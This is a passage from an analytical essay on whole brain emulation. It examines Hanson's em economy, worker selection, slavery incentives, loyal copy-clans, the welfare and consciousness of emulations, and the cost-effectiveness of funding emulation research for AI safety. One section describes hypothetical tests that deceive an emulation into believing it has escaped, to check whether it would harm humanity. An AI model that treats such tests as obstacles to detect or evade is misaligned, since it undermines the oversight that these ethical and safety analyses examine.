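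Hanson expects emulated workers to care less about wild nature, because they could visit virtual parks cheaply and would have little fear that destroying nature would kill them. This argument is convincing only to the extent that people now protect nature out of self-interest.

Oesterheld's prediction about suffering is more worrying. Emulations might suffer little, because they could control their surroundings and to some extent their own brains. People who rarely suffer may care less about the suffering of others, though he says only that suffering less and caring less probably correlate. An emulation would also remember whatever the original person went through, so this is quite weak evidence that emulations would be callous.

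The prediction about charity is more reliable, about as reliable as the prediction of low wages. Emulations would work longer for less money, so each would have less to give than members of today's elites do. But there would be so many emulations that we can't infer how much they would give in total. Hanson also thinks their society might have less need for aid to the poor, schools and hospitals, and Oesterheld suggests they might support other kinds of charity instead.

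The predictions about authority are alarming but weakly supported. People in poor countries today tend to have more traditional values, and emulations would be poor. So Hanson expects them to value self-sacrifice, patriotism and hierarchy more than we do, and to be less bothered by violence against foreigners, children, slaves and animals. The prediction about animals contradicts Oesterheld's. But poverty today usually brings hunger, disease and bad schools, and emulations would have none of these. Lenders would also choose them from among the most successful people alive, many of whom grew up rich. Hanson expects most emulations to have lived at least 50 subjective years, and says that their age suggests less war even though their poverty suggests more.

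Religious people are apparently more productive but less innovative, so Oesterheld leaves open whether emulated workers would be religious. Hanson expects religions to adapt.

Oesterheld suggests that employers may eventually want to emulate children, who could adapt more easily to the new world. If the scan destroys the brain, the first parents to agree might be unusually ruthless, and because psychopathy is partly heritable, their children might be too. This reasoning is plausible, though employers could let one copy of each child grow up before making millions more.

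Oesterheld warns that these arguments should shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most". He was trying to guess the values of emulations in other civilisations as well as our own, which is even harder. By that standard, someone who is 50% confident that emulations would care more about animals than we do should still be below 60% after hearing the argument about farming. That limit seems right for arguments from poverty, comfort or age, but too cautious for willingness to be copied if anyone is free to make copies, because emulations unwilling to be copied would soon be a tiny minority.

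### Would employers choose slaves?

The workers in Hanson's book are poor but sociable, talented and ambitious. Caplan thinks selection would produce very different people. In his Econlib review, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life".

In a later post, Caplan argues that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He expects no law to protect them, so biological humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in based on their own interests. He says an owner's only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is not knowing how much she can do.

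Caplan points out that an owner who kills every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of them. Owners who can't tell laziness from inability therefore do better if they also offer rewards. With emulated workers, an owner can measure ability by making a few dozen copies of a worker, telling them their lives depend on the results and recording what they achieve. Every later copy then has to match that record or suffer horrible pain. If the owner chose docile people to copy, he seldom needs to carry out the threat.

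Hanson's main reply is that slavery yields little profit when wages are low. He told Gizmodo that, historically, higher wages tempted slavers. Caplan's own lecture notes, in Bet On It's *Why Do Slaves Cost Money?*, support the principle. He writes that slaves had a price because free workers have always earned more than subsistence.

If the hardware costs \$1,000 a year and a free emulation earns \$1,010, owning her is worth \$10 a year, and guarding her could easily cost more. If she earns \$1,500, owning her is worth \$500 a year. So the strength of Hanson's reply depends on whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, as McCluskey asks. At the top of Hanson's range, where wages are about four times the cost of hardware, an owner could keep \$3,000 a year.

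Attempts to keep wages up could therefore make slavery more tempting. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, gives the example of Russia, where the ruling class tied peasants to the land when labour became scarce. A minimum wage for emulations would create the same danger unless the government also enforced a ban on slavery.

But the \$10 figure assumes that slaves and free workers produce the same amount. If enslaving the \$1,010 worker made her 5% more productive, her owner would gain another \$50 a year, five times what he saved on wages. So the dispute is about whether fear or docility makes people work better.

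Hanson has the better evidence for skilled work. *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, reviews the economics of slavery and finds that pain worked best as a motivator for tasks like rowing a galley or picking cotton. When work needed judgement or initiative, owners often gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some of their earnings. Hanson found no data on docility in slaves, but personality research links docility to neuroticism, which goes with lower productivity. In *My Caplan Turing Test* he adds that docility would be worth so much to an owner only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would have the advantage.

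Caplan's best counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists worked under threat of death and quickly gave Stalin the bomb. It shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but one case isn't enough to show whether fear improved their work. As for docility, *Robin's Turing Test*, on Caplan's blog Bet On It, notes that owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and that a docile slave saves the owner that expense.

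Hanson's history is not entirely reliable. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) says that some of the review's statements are wrong. The first passage he quotes puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, but in 1860 they were about a third of the population of the American slave states. Even if slavery was rare in the past, that is not very reassuring about emulations, because Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job in which slavery was profitable. A commenter on Hanson's review adds that an owner could brutalise one emulation and then copy her, which would spread the cost over all the copies.

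Caplan is probably right that employers would prefer compliant people, but it doesn't follow that emulated workers would have little human personality, as he concludes. A meek person can still have a marriage, a religion and a sense of humour. Hanson may distinguish too sharply between slavery and debt. He says that work is more like slavery the harder it is to change jobs. A copy who was created for one job, owes money for her hardware and competes with a million others who have exactly the same skills might be unable to leave even though she is legally free.

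Caplan thinks docile emulations would be good for biological humans. He writes on Econlib that robot-like emulations would leave humans in charge, whereas human-like ones would probably do terrible things to humans. He also doubts that emulations would be conscious, and says his scenario would be a great outcome if they were not.

### Clans that act as one

Emulations might also be obedient out of loyalty to their own copies. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

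People could become willing to do this for several reasons. Some believe they survive as long as somebody with their memories and character does. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Other people might expect to die but accept it for a cause. Even a selfish emulation has a reason to encourage loyalty among her copies. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want them to care about each other.

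A loyal clan could try a new teaching method on a million copies, keep the best and delete the rest without anyone objecting. It could also limit its numbers to keep its wages up, without relying on courts to stop members from copying themselves. Even a small advantage might be decisive in a competitive market. If other emulations earn 1% more than their hardware costs and a loyal clan gets 5% more work out of the same hardware, the clan can bid up the hardware rent until the others can't pay it.

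The political consequences could be even larger. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one thoroughly tested person, and replace each copy with a fresh one before her loyalties had time to change. There might be enough copies to assign one to every other resident. Shulman says such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

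Superorganisms might also be more willing to start wars. Shulman imagines a country that can completely destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who each want to live would see this as a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism it would resemble an ordinary round of deletions. The superorganism would also lose a lot of hardware, but an economy that doubled every month could recover from a tenth of its size in less than four months.

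Loyal copies could also help to keep the peace. Two countries that distrusted each other could form inspection teams with copies from both sides, let them send only short public messages, and then return them to a saved state so that they took no secrets home. Shulman thinks a network of such agreements could grow into a single world authority. This authority could stop clans from competing by making ever riskier changes to their own minds, a process that might otherwise end in a population that cared about nothing we value. But the authority might itself have bad values, and nobody would be left to oppose it.

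Identical copies do not automatically share aims, however. If two copies each want above all to stay alive and there is a computer for only one of them, they are in conflict. Hanson expected some copy families to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart, and thought that a member of a million-copy clan would try even harder to be different. Frequent resets would limit these differences, but superorganisms still need founders who care more about some common goal than about themselves.

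### Twenty copies and a donation

Copies could cooperate without being so devoted to one another. Oesterheld imagines an emulation and 19 copies of it playing a donation game. Suppose each of the 20 chooses, alone and in secret, whether to keep \$5 or give it up. Whenever one gives it up, the organiser pays \$2 to each of the other 19.

Each player ends up with \$5 if they all keep the money and \$38 if they all give it. But whatever the others do, each player is \$5 better off keeping hers, so a group of strangers could easily end up with \$5 each.

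A copy has something else to consider. The other 19 have her memories and her habits of thought, and they face the same decision. Whatever she decides, they will probably decide too. If each of them makes the same choice as she does with probability $q$, she can expect to do better by giving when

$$38q > 5 + 38(1-q), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{43}{76} \approx 0.57$$

Copies who separated that morning would surely agree more often than that, though copies who had spent fifty years in different jobs might not.

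Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Under causal decision theory, she should keep the \$5, because only an action's effects matter and her choice doesn't affect what the other copies do. Under some other theories, she should give, because what her choice indicates about theirs also matters. For us this is mostly a thought experiment, but emulations could face such choices at work. Clans whose members gave would end up with more than seven times as much money from each game, so they would tend to grow faster whichever theory is correct.

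Oesterheld thinks the effect may still not be very important in practice. Copies who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate to protect their reputations, and a clan can write contracts or share a bank account. Reasoning from similarity helps most when copies can't communicate or enforce an agreement. Caplan's slaves would be in that position. Their owner could prevent them from talking, but each might still be able to figure out when all the others would stop working.

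### Would these still be human values?

The hope that emulation would make AI safer relies on copied people starting with human values. Selection does not immediately remove those values, because lenders can choose only among people who exist. Once the most willing of those people dominate, Hanson expects values to change further only as far as they drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

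But human values vary widely, and lenders would pick unusual people who are willing to work twelve hours a day for little more than their upkeep and to let most of their copies end within a day. Lenders would not be screening for kindness. Productive people do tend to be agreeable and conscientious, which is mildly reassuring, but someone who is pleasant to colleagues may care very little about strangers.

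Values could change much further once engineers can alter minds. Alexander expects employers to remove everything that distracts from work, starting with sexual desire. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that apparent distractions are often useful. He argues that breaks raise output even in motivated workers, that people notice hidden problems when their minds wander, and that love helps people form relationships that support their work.

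This is a good argument against making crude changes early on, but it supports keeping human traits only while they are profitable. It also applies poorly to the short-lived copies who do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, because a copy who exists for an hour has little use for breaks or love affairs.

A safety project would therefore have to choose its emulations for their character and keep control over who copied them. It could preserve their values with resets, but it might grow more slowly than less scrupulous competitors. Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations, in the hope that any superorganisms that grow from them will be benevolent. He is right to stress the earliest ones, because in the example of 10,000 emulations, copies of one person made up 99% of the population within twenty months. A flaw in her character could be very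 hard to correct by the time anyone noticed it.

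## Whether emulated lives would be good

Most of the emulations who came to dominate Hanson's economy would say they were glad to exist, because lenders would choose to copy people who felt that way. But people can be glad to exist and still have bad lives. With trillions of emulations, it would matter a great deal whether most of them had good lives.

### Poverty without its usual miseries

Emulations would be poor because most of their pay would go to hardware. Hanson does not think they would have to suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, physical pain or dirt. They would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings where nobody could hit them. Simulated characters clever enough to be good company would usually cost too much, so emulations would be friends with each other. Employers would usually copy whole teams at once, so a new copy would wake up among people it knew.

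If the law lets emulations veto copies of themselves, a copy has some say in whether she exists, which none of us had. She can look at how older copies in the same job have fared, which tells her more about her future than a school-leaver knows about a career. Hanson also expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, so a copy who regretted the decision could end her life.

He adds that productive people tend to be happier, and that employers would copy productive people. So he thinks this world would do well if we judge it by how many creatures find their lives worth living. He asks readers who dislike this world to try seeing it as its residents would before disowning those residents.

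### Holidays, reward and theft

Working twelve-hour days for wages little above the cost of hardware sounds grim, though many people today choose such hours. The more disturbing objections concern what employers and criminals could do with copies of emulated people.

Alexander's review in Slate Star Codex describes an emulation who is on holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts work in a good mood. But for every 24 hours she spends on holiday, her copies work 24,000 hours. If asked at the start of the shift how their lives had been, the copies would truthfully give a very favourable answer, but it would be almost no evidence of how most of those hours felt.

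Alexander worries more about changes to the workers' minds. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to just the brain regions that matter, so that a worker's attention never wandered. They could also control her reward centre to make any task feel wonderful, which Alexander thinks would be more abject than slavery. She might be one of the luckiest people who ever lived if pleasure is all that makes a life good, but she would have lost most of what matters if a good life also requires freedom or friendship. Alexander concedes that utilitarians will find it hard to object to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because he cares about his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

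Hanson says that most emulations would fear the theft of their minds, partly because thieves could torture the copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that somebody could imprison, abuse and kill digital minds inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. A thief who ran a stolen copy at 1,000 times human speed could make it suffer for 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. The cost of hardware would limit how many copies the thief could torture, but not how badly.

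Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest digital inspectors who would report any crime they found and forget everything else. This might protect legitimate privacy, but it would work only on machines the authorities knew about.

### When deletion is death

Hanson compares the end of a short-lived copy to forgetting an evening. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg on why this comparison might be reasonable. He says death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including any suffering it involves and the irreversible end of someone's experience and identity. An emulation who is destroyed and then restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, losing her memories since the last save.

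On this account, the loss grows as a copy builds up a life of her own, so a copy who existed for an hour loses only an hour. Alexander also describes a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings at the end of their careers, and then all but one randomly chosen copy disappear. The survivor gets thousands of times what she could have saved alone. By then every copy has decades of her own memories and perhaps her own marriage, and restoring the original would not bring those back. The scheme seems hard to distinguish from killing nearly all of them, even if they agreed to it when they were young.

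Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, note that if death is bad because of the future it takes away, deleting an emulation could be worse than an ordinary death, since the emulation might have lived indefinitely. They also doubt that backups solve the problem, because somebody has to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody destroys them, and a backup does the emulation no good if nobody runs it.

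*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explores the idea that quantum physics, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state, may limit how well anyone could predict a biological brain. This limit would not apply to an emulation stored as a computer file, which can be copied. If that difference matters morally, we might be able to write rules for deleting emulations without first settling whether they are conscious. Rules about torturing them would still depend on the answer, because torture matters mainly if somebody feels it.

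### What a selected worker's approval is worth

Suppose lenders interview 10,000 people about working as emulations. A hundred would thrive and approve of their lives. Another fifty would be miserable but still approve of their lives, out of meekness, religious duty or poor self-knowledge. The other 9,850 refuse. If lenders copy the 150 equally, a third of the workers will be miserable even though all of them approve of their lives.

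The workers' unanimous approval is almost no evidence about whether their conditions were good. A visitor would have found the same unanimity under almost any conditions, because nobody copied the people who objected. One worker's approval is no less reliable than it was before this selection, since two thirds of the people who approved were going to thrive before any copying began.

Further competition could also make individual approval less reliable. The fifty might accept worse treatment than the hundred, making them cheaper to employ. If their clans grew 10% faster each month, 61% of the workers would be miserable after a year, though all of them would still approve.

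Bostrom and Shulman have this danger in mind when they say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard for digital minds. One unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass, or someone could engineer minds to consent. They think we should try to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. They also think we should create minds able to judge their own creation only if those minds are likely to approve of it.

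The best reply is that employers want good work as well as consent, and misery usually makes people work worse. If the hundred who thrive are productive enough to outweigh their higher demands, their clans will grow faster and the miserable ones will shrink. Giving a life to the people most likely to enjoy it is also one way of making lives good. We don't ordinarily dismiss a surgeon who says she loves her work because hospitals prefer to hire people who love surgery.

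This reply is strong while employers can only choose among existing people. It is much weaker once they can edit minds, because an engineer might increase a worker's approval without improving anything else about her life. The reply also relies on a correlation between happiness and productivity among people who are paid and promoted for being productive. If success causes much of their happiness, an emulation who earns the same as a million identical colleagues may lack that happiness.

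Edited workers might have lost the ability to object, so we would want evidence that doesn't depend on their approval. Employers could offer workers a comfortable retirement and see how many left. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it.

### Hanson's ratings

Caplan asked Hanson to rate three possible futures from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best), and Econlib (2016) published the answers. Hanson gave 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it naturally goes extinct, 5 to reaching the emulation stage, and 4.9 to the same outcome if biological humans die out a year later.

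Caplan was appalled that Hanson took off only a tenth of a point for human extinction. He thinks extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations would not mitigate it. He also thinks the ratings explain why Hanson takes so little interest in what happens to humanity in the book. Hanson replied in the comments that 0.1 is a "HUGE harm", because the scale covers the value of the entire future. He accused Caplan of caring only about creatures made of atoms with eight protons (oxygen).

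Hanson is right that the ratings don't show indifference. If the three points between 2 and 5 stood for three trillion good lives, 0.1 would stand for 100 billion, more than ten times the number of people now alive. But the ratings commit him to a trade most people would refuse, because they make certain human extinction after emulations arrive only as bad as a one in thirty chance that emulations never arrive.

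His joke about oxygen also doesn't address part of Caplan's complaint. A reader on Econlib asks how bad it would be if everyone woke up tomorrow inside a computer, with the same mind and access to a cheap robot body. Biological humanity would then be gone, but arguably nobody would have died. But in the future Hanson rates at 4.9, billions of people who never became emulations would presumably die, and one can object to those deaths without caring whether people are biological.

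The ratings provide little evidence about whether emulated lives would be good. Hanson rates the emulation stage 5 because it would give civilisation a decent chance of continuing further, and someone who thought emulated lives were barely worth living could choose the same numbers for that reason.

In practice the two sides might not have to give up much. Bostrom and Shulman consider a future in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that benefit enormously from them. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. It could also be more than 90% as good by ordinary human standards as giving everything to humans, because the economy would be so rich. Hanson also prefers human survival to extinction, so he has no reason to object to such a bargain.

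### A trillion emulations or ten billion people

Suppose, for illustration, that we must choose between a world with a trillion emulations, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, and a world with ten billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. A life with a welfare of zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| | Emulations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
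| Welfare of each | 1 | 50 |
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Average welfare | 1 | 50 |

On the total view, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, the emulations' world is twice as good. On the average view, the people's world is fifty times as good.

Both views have awkward implications. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view implies that adding the trillion emulations to the ten billion people would be a disaster, because average welfare would fall from 50 to about 1.5. Yet no human would be worse off, and every emulation would have a life worth living.

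Now suppose we aren't sure that emulations are conscious. Let $p$ be the probability that they are, and assume that they have no welfare if they aren't. On the total view, the people's world has the higher expected value if

$$p \times 10^{12} \times 1 < 10^{10} \times 50, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So even somebody who accepts the total view should choose the ten billion people if she thinks emulations are probably not conscious.

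The threshold depends heavily on how good the emulations' lives would be. Low pay does not necessarily mean low welfare, and if Hanson is right about their comfort, their welfare might be 10 instead of 1. The total view would then favour them if there were more than a 5% chance that they were conscious. But suppose their welfare is 1 and thieves torture one emulation in a thousand so badly that her welfare is −1,000. That would cancel out all the good in the other lives. Computer security could therefore matter more to the total than working hours.

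### Would they be conscious?

Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, because the right computation is enough, whatever carries it out. They add that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. Almost everyone who accepts the first claim should accept the second.

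People who doubt the first claim can appeal to the distinction between simulating a brain and duplicating it. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, while a duplicate also shares the relevant physical properties and causal processes. Perhaps a simulated pain doesn't hurt, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. An emulation on an ordinary computer would be a simulation. Hardware whose parts physically work like neurons might make it easier to build a duplicate.

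Sandberg told Live Science that we may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it feels conscious. He expects the answer to be philosophically relevant, but it would be weaker evidence than it seems. An accurate emulation of a woman who says she is conscious will say the same, whether or not it is conscious, because its makers have copied whatever in the brain produces the words.

In their other argument, Bostrom and Shulman use this as evidence for their side. They think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why we talk about it. If a process in the brain explains such talk and the emulation runs the same process, it would be strange for the emulation to say the same things for the same reasons but feel nothing. This makes consciousness seem more likely than not in an accurate emulation, at least to anyone who accepts that brain processes explain what we say. The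 argument is weaker for an emulation made by training a neural network to imitate someone's behaviour, since the network may produce the same words in a different way.

Welfare might not require consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. It lists desires, and the ability to reflect and act for reasons, among the features that might be enough. A faithful emulation would probably have both. If they are enough, $p$ in the example should be the probability that emulations have welfare, which may be higher than the probability that they are conscious.

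### Do a million copies count a million times?

So far, every emulation in the example has counted as a separate life. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether that is right. He imagines several 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. Scientists can scan one of them, Alice, and run the same emulated life $N$ times, or scan $N$ patients and give each one emulated life. Every emulation is sealed off from the others and from the outside world, so no Alice knows about any other. Running Alice repeatedly is cheaper because it requires only one scan.

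If the value of lives adds up, the scientists should choose Alice. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people, an intuition he calls "replication inferiority". A stronger view, "replication futility", holds that running Alice's life again adds nothing. Kent argues that tiny differences, such as a slightly different shade of red in one copy, couldn't change the verdict much, so either view would also apply to nearly identical lives.

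Bostrom and Shulman disagree, saying that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. Replication futility seems hard to accept when the experience is painful. If repeating a good life adds nothing good, repeating an hour of agony presumably adds nothing bad, so a torturer who ran the same hour a million times would do no more harm than one who ran it once. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still value variety, and so prefer a billion different people to a billion copies of Alice, while accepting that each copy's experience counts.

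Hanson's workers would mostly be copies of about 1,000 people, but they wouldn't live identical lives. Two copies of a lawyer who spend thirty years with different clients and husbands would differ far more than Kent's copies do. Kent's argument applies better to short-lived copies who start from the same rested state and do almost the same task. If many of the trillion emulations were like that, someone who accepts Kent's intuition would have to discount them. A discount of more than half would again make the ten billion people the better outcome on the total view.

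### Virtual mice and failed volunteers

Researchers would face some of these questions long before there was an economy of emulations, because they would practise by emulating animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with the real one. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, he thinks it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. Since nobody can prove whether the emulation suffers, he would assume that it does and give it virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system. This precaution would be easy to take in many experiments, but not in a study of pain.

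Emulated mice might eventually spare real ones from experiments. But making accurate virtual animals would probably require experiments on living animals first, as Gizmodo reported from one of Sandberg's talks. Any calculation of how much suffering the research prevents would have to count the suffering those experiments cause.

Human emulation is harder to justify, because the first scans will destroy the volunteers' brains. Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. An early scan might also produce a brain-damaged emulation, and he thinks researchers would have a duty to care for her. They might not be allowed to switch her off, and he is unsure whether they could put her in storage while they worked on a better version. Engineers normally learn by trial and error, which here could create disabled people who need care indefinitely.

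*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends choosing first volunteers who have no brain injury or mental disorder and who are not too close to the research, since people close to it might feel obliged to take part. It also discusses whether an emulation must honour a contract signed by the person she was copied from, and whether researchers may terminate her if she stops working. She would remember signing the contract, which is a reason to take the promise seriously. But employers may not kill people for breaking a contract, and her being software is not a good reason to treat her differently.

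The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global moratorium on research that could create artificial experience. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he fears a "suffering explosion" that we might be unable to detect or control. Copying makes this fear especially plausible for emulation, because a fault that causes pain in one emulation would also be present in every copy of it.

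### Emma, and the conflict with safety

Testing an emulation thoroughly enough to trust it may require mistreating it. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent, and she later spends a long time in states resembling dreams or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, to see whether she would harm humanity. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. She and her copies go through about ten billion subjective years of this before full release.

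Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including suffering, deception, brainwashing and confinement. They argue that some of these wrongs are hard to avoid, because the tests work only if she doesn't recognise them as tests. They don't claim that her case is typical.

The company might try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says you can't justify stealing \$1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for later versions of Emma would also do nothing for the damaged early ones. Her consent doesn't solve the problem either, because the company can't obtain it before the process that makes her able to give it, and it can't be informed while the company is deceiving her.

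An ordeal on the scale of Emma's is unlikely. At the \$350 million per subjective year estimated in the 2026 memo on LessWrong, ten billion years would cost \$3.5 quintillion, or \$3.5 trillion even if the price fell a millionfold. But a company that can afford only a few thousand years of tests will know less about whether she is safe.

A faithful copy of one volunteer would avoid some of the other problems. She would be coherent from the start, and she could agree before the scan to surprise tests and resets. Hanson expects emulations to accept occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, much as some employees now accept random drug tests. Prior agreement would make the deception much easier to defend. It would do less to justify painful tests, since we don't usually let people sign away their right to stop an experiment that hurts. Schons also expects researchers to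 build the first human emulation, like Emma, with data from many brains, so prior agreement might not be available in that case.

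## What altruists should do about emulation

Someone with money or years of work to give can estimate what they would achieve in emulation by multiplying three numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the future is one in which emulation matters, $v$ the good at stake if it does, and $d$ the amount by which her effort raises the chance of securing that good. Research on emulation may also help AI developers, and this harm, $s$, occurs whether or not emulation ever matters. The value of her effort is therefore

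$$p\,v\,d - s$$

If $p$ is 1%, the benefit shrinks a hundredfold but the harm stays the same size.

People disagree about what to include in $v$. Many count only existential risk. Someone who also counts the emulations' own lives could get a much larger $v$, or a negative one if she expects most of those lives to be miserable. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is confident that the lives would be numerous and worth living. A commenter replies that the era Hanson describes lasts a few years out of trillions and stays mostly in the Solar System, so a total utilitarian should regard those lives as negligible. That seems right for anyone who expects civilisation to last that long. Her $v$ then consists mainly of the emulation era's effects on everything afterwards.

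The table gives the beliefs that make each of five options look best.

| Option | Timing | Spillover to AI | Emulations' values and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund emulation | Emulation first, or a long halt to AI | Small | Trustworthy people with decent lives |
| Fund only brain maps | AGI at least a decade away | Small from maps, large from models of learning | Human drives are worth copying into AI |
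| Discourage the research | AI first, but not soon | Large | Untrustworthy or miserable |
| Prepare law and institutions | Digital workers eventually, in either order | Makes no difference | Depend on who may copy whom, and on what terms |
| Leave it alone | AGI soon, with no halt | Small | Hardly matter |

### When a grant for emulation would matter

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the first option and concludes that it is probably poor value. It argues that emulations would have no role if AI development continues, because they would arrive after AGI and cost far more. The most hopeful case is a worldwide halt to AI that gives somebody time to build emulations and use them. Even then, a grant that speeds up the work matters only if the halt lasts long enough to finish the emulations with the grant but not without it, so the grant makes no difference if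 the halt is very stable or very fragile.

Suppose the halt collapses at a constant rate of $h$ a month, so that it survives for $t$ months with probability $e^{-ht}$. Emulations take $T$ months to build, and the grant saves $\Delta$ of those months. The chance that the halt collapses during the months saved is about

$$V = h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

To find the rate at which the grant helps most, set the derivative to zero:

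$$\frac{dV}{dh} = \Delta\,e^{-hT}(1-hT) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{1}{T}, \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{\Delta}{eT}$$

The grant therefore helps most when the expected length of the halt equals the building time. The memo's author assumes that emulations take 12 months to build and that \$100 million saves 0.3 of a month. The greatest possible gain is then $0.3/(2.718 \times 12)$, or about 0.9%. The same formula gives smaller gains for other halts:

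| Expected length of halt | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Since nobody can count on a halt of the ideal length, the author uses 0.3%. The other two numbers are a 1% chance that the world halts AI and emulations turn out to be useful, and a ten-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying the three gives

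$$0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.003 = 0.000003$$

So spending \$100 million lowers existential risk by three in a million, or 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

This return is poor only compared with other work on existential risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, reducing its probability by three in a million would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about \$4,000 each, without counting future generations. But the calculation leaves out the harm, $s$.

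### Why \$100 million saves only nine days

Once AGI exists, the author expects researchers to need 3–12 months to find the update rules, 2–4 months to test the process on mice and 2–4 months to scan a human brain. Finding the update rules is the bottleneck, and the author thinks nobody can finish it without AI that is close to AGI. Researchers could scan mice and manufacture microscopes during that search, so doing those things earlier would save little time. A later AI would also redo most of the intellectual work that a grant could fund now.

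The author's estimates for a \$100 million grant depend only slightly on when AGI arrives:

| Years until AGI | Spending by everybody else | Grant's share of the total | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | \$100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | \$250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | \$600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | \$3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

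If AGI comes later, the field has more time to learn something that stays useful, but a grant is a smaller share of the field's spending.

These estimates of the savings could be much too low if early work on the update rules remains useful. Research that made one batch of laboratory neurons unnecessary could save up to three months, ten times the author's figure, and the benefit would also rise about tenfold. Unfortunately, AI developers would learn more about how the cortex learns from this work than from any other. So the grants that would speed up emulation most probably also have the largest $s$.

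### Changing the assumptions

The estimate is proportional to the assumed 1%. At 0.1%, the estimate for a \$100 million grant is 0.03 basis points per billion dollars, and at 10% it is 3. The 1% is the chance both that emulations can do something for safety that nothing cheaper can, and that governments see enough danger to halt AI and manage to cooperate. If these conditions were independent, a 10% chance of each would give 1%, as would a 50% chance of a halt and a 2% chance that emulations are useful.

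A donor could also wait until a halt begins. In the example with two 10% chances, the start of a halt raises $p$ from 1% to 10%, so money that saves the same nine days is worth ten times as much. But by then, governments willing to halt AI might pay for emulations themselves, in which case her donation would make little difference.

The scenario also assumes that AI does most of the laboratory work. If governments halted AI at today's level, human researchers would have to do it, and emulation would take more than twenty years on the optimistic schedule. No smarter AI would later redo the work a grant had paid for. The memo puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so \$100 million would fund the field for several years. If that money brought emulation forward by one year out of 22, the greatest possible gain would be $1/(22e)$, or 1.7%. With the other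 numbers unchanged, that comes to 1.7 basis points per billion dollars. However, the gain depends on the halt lasting two decades.

### Counting the harm

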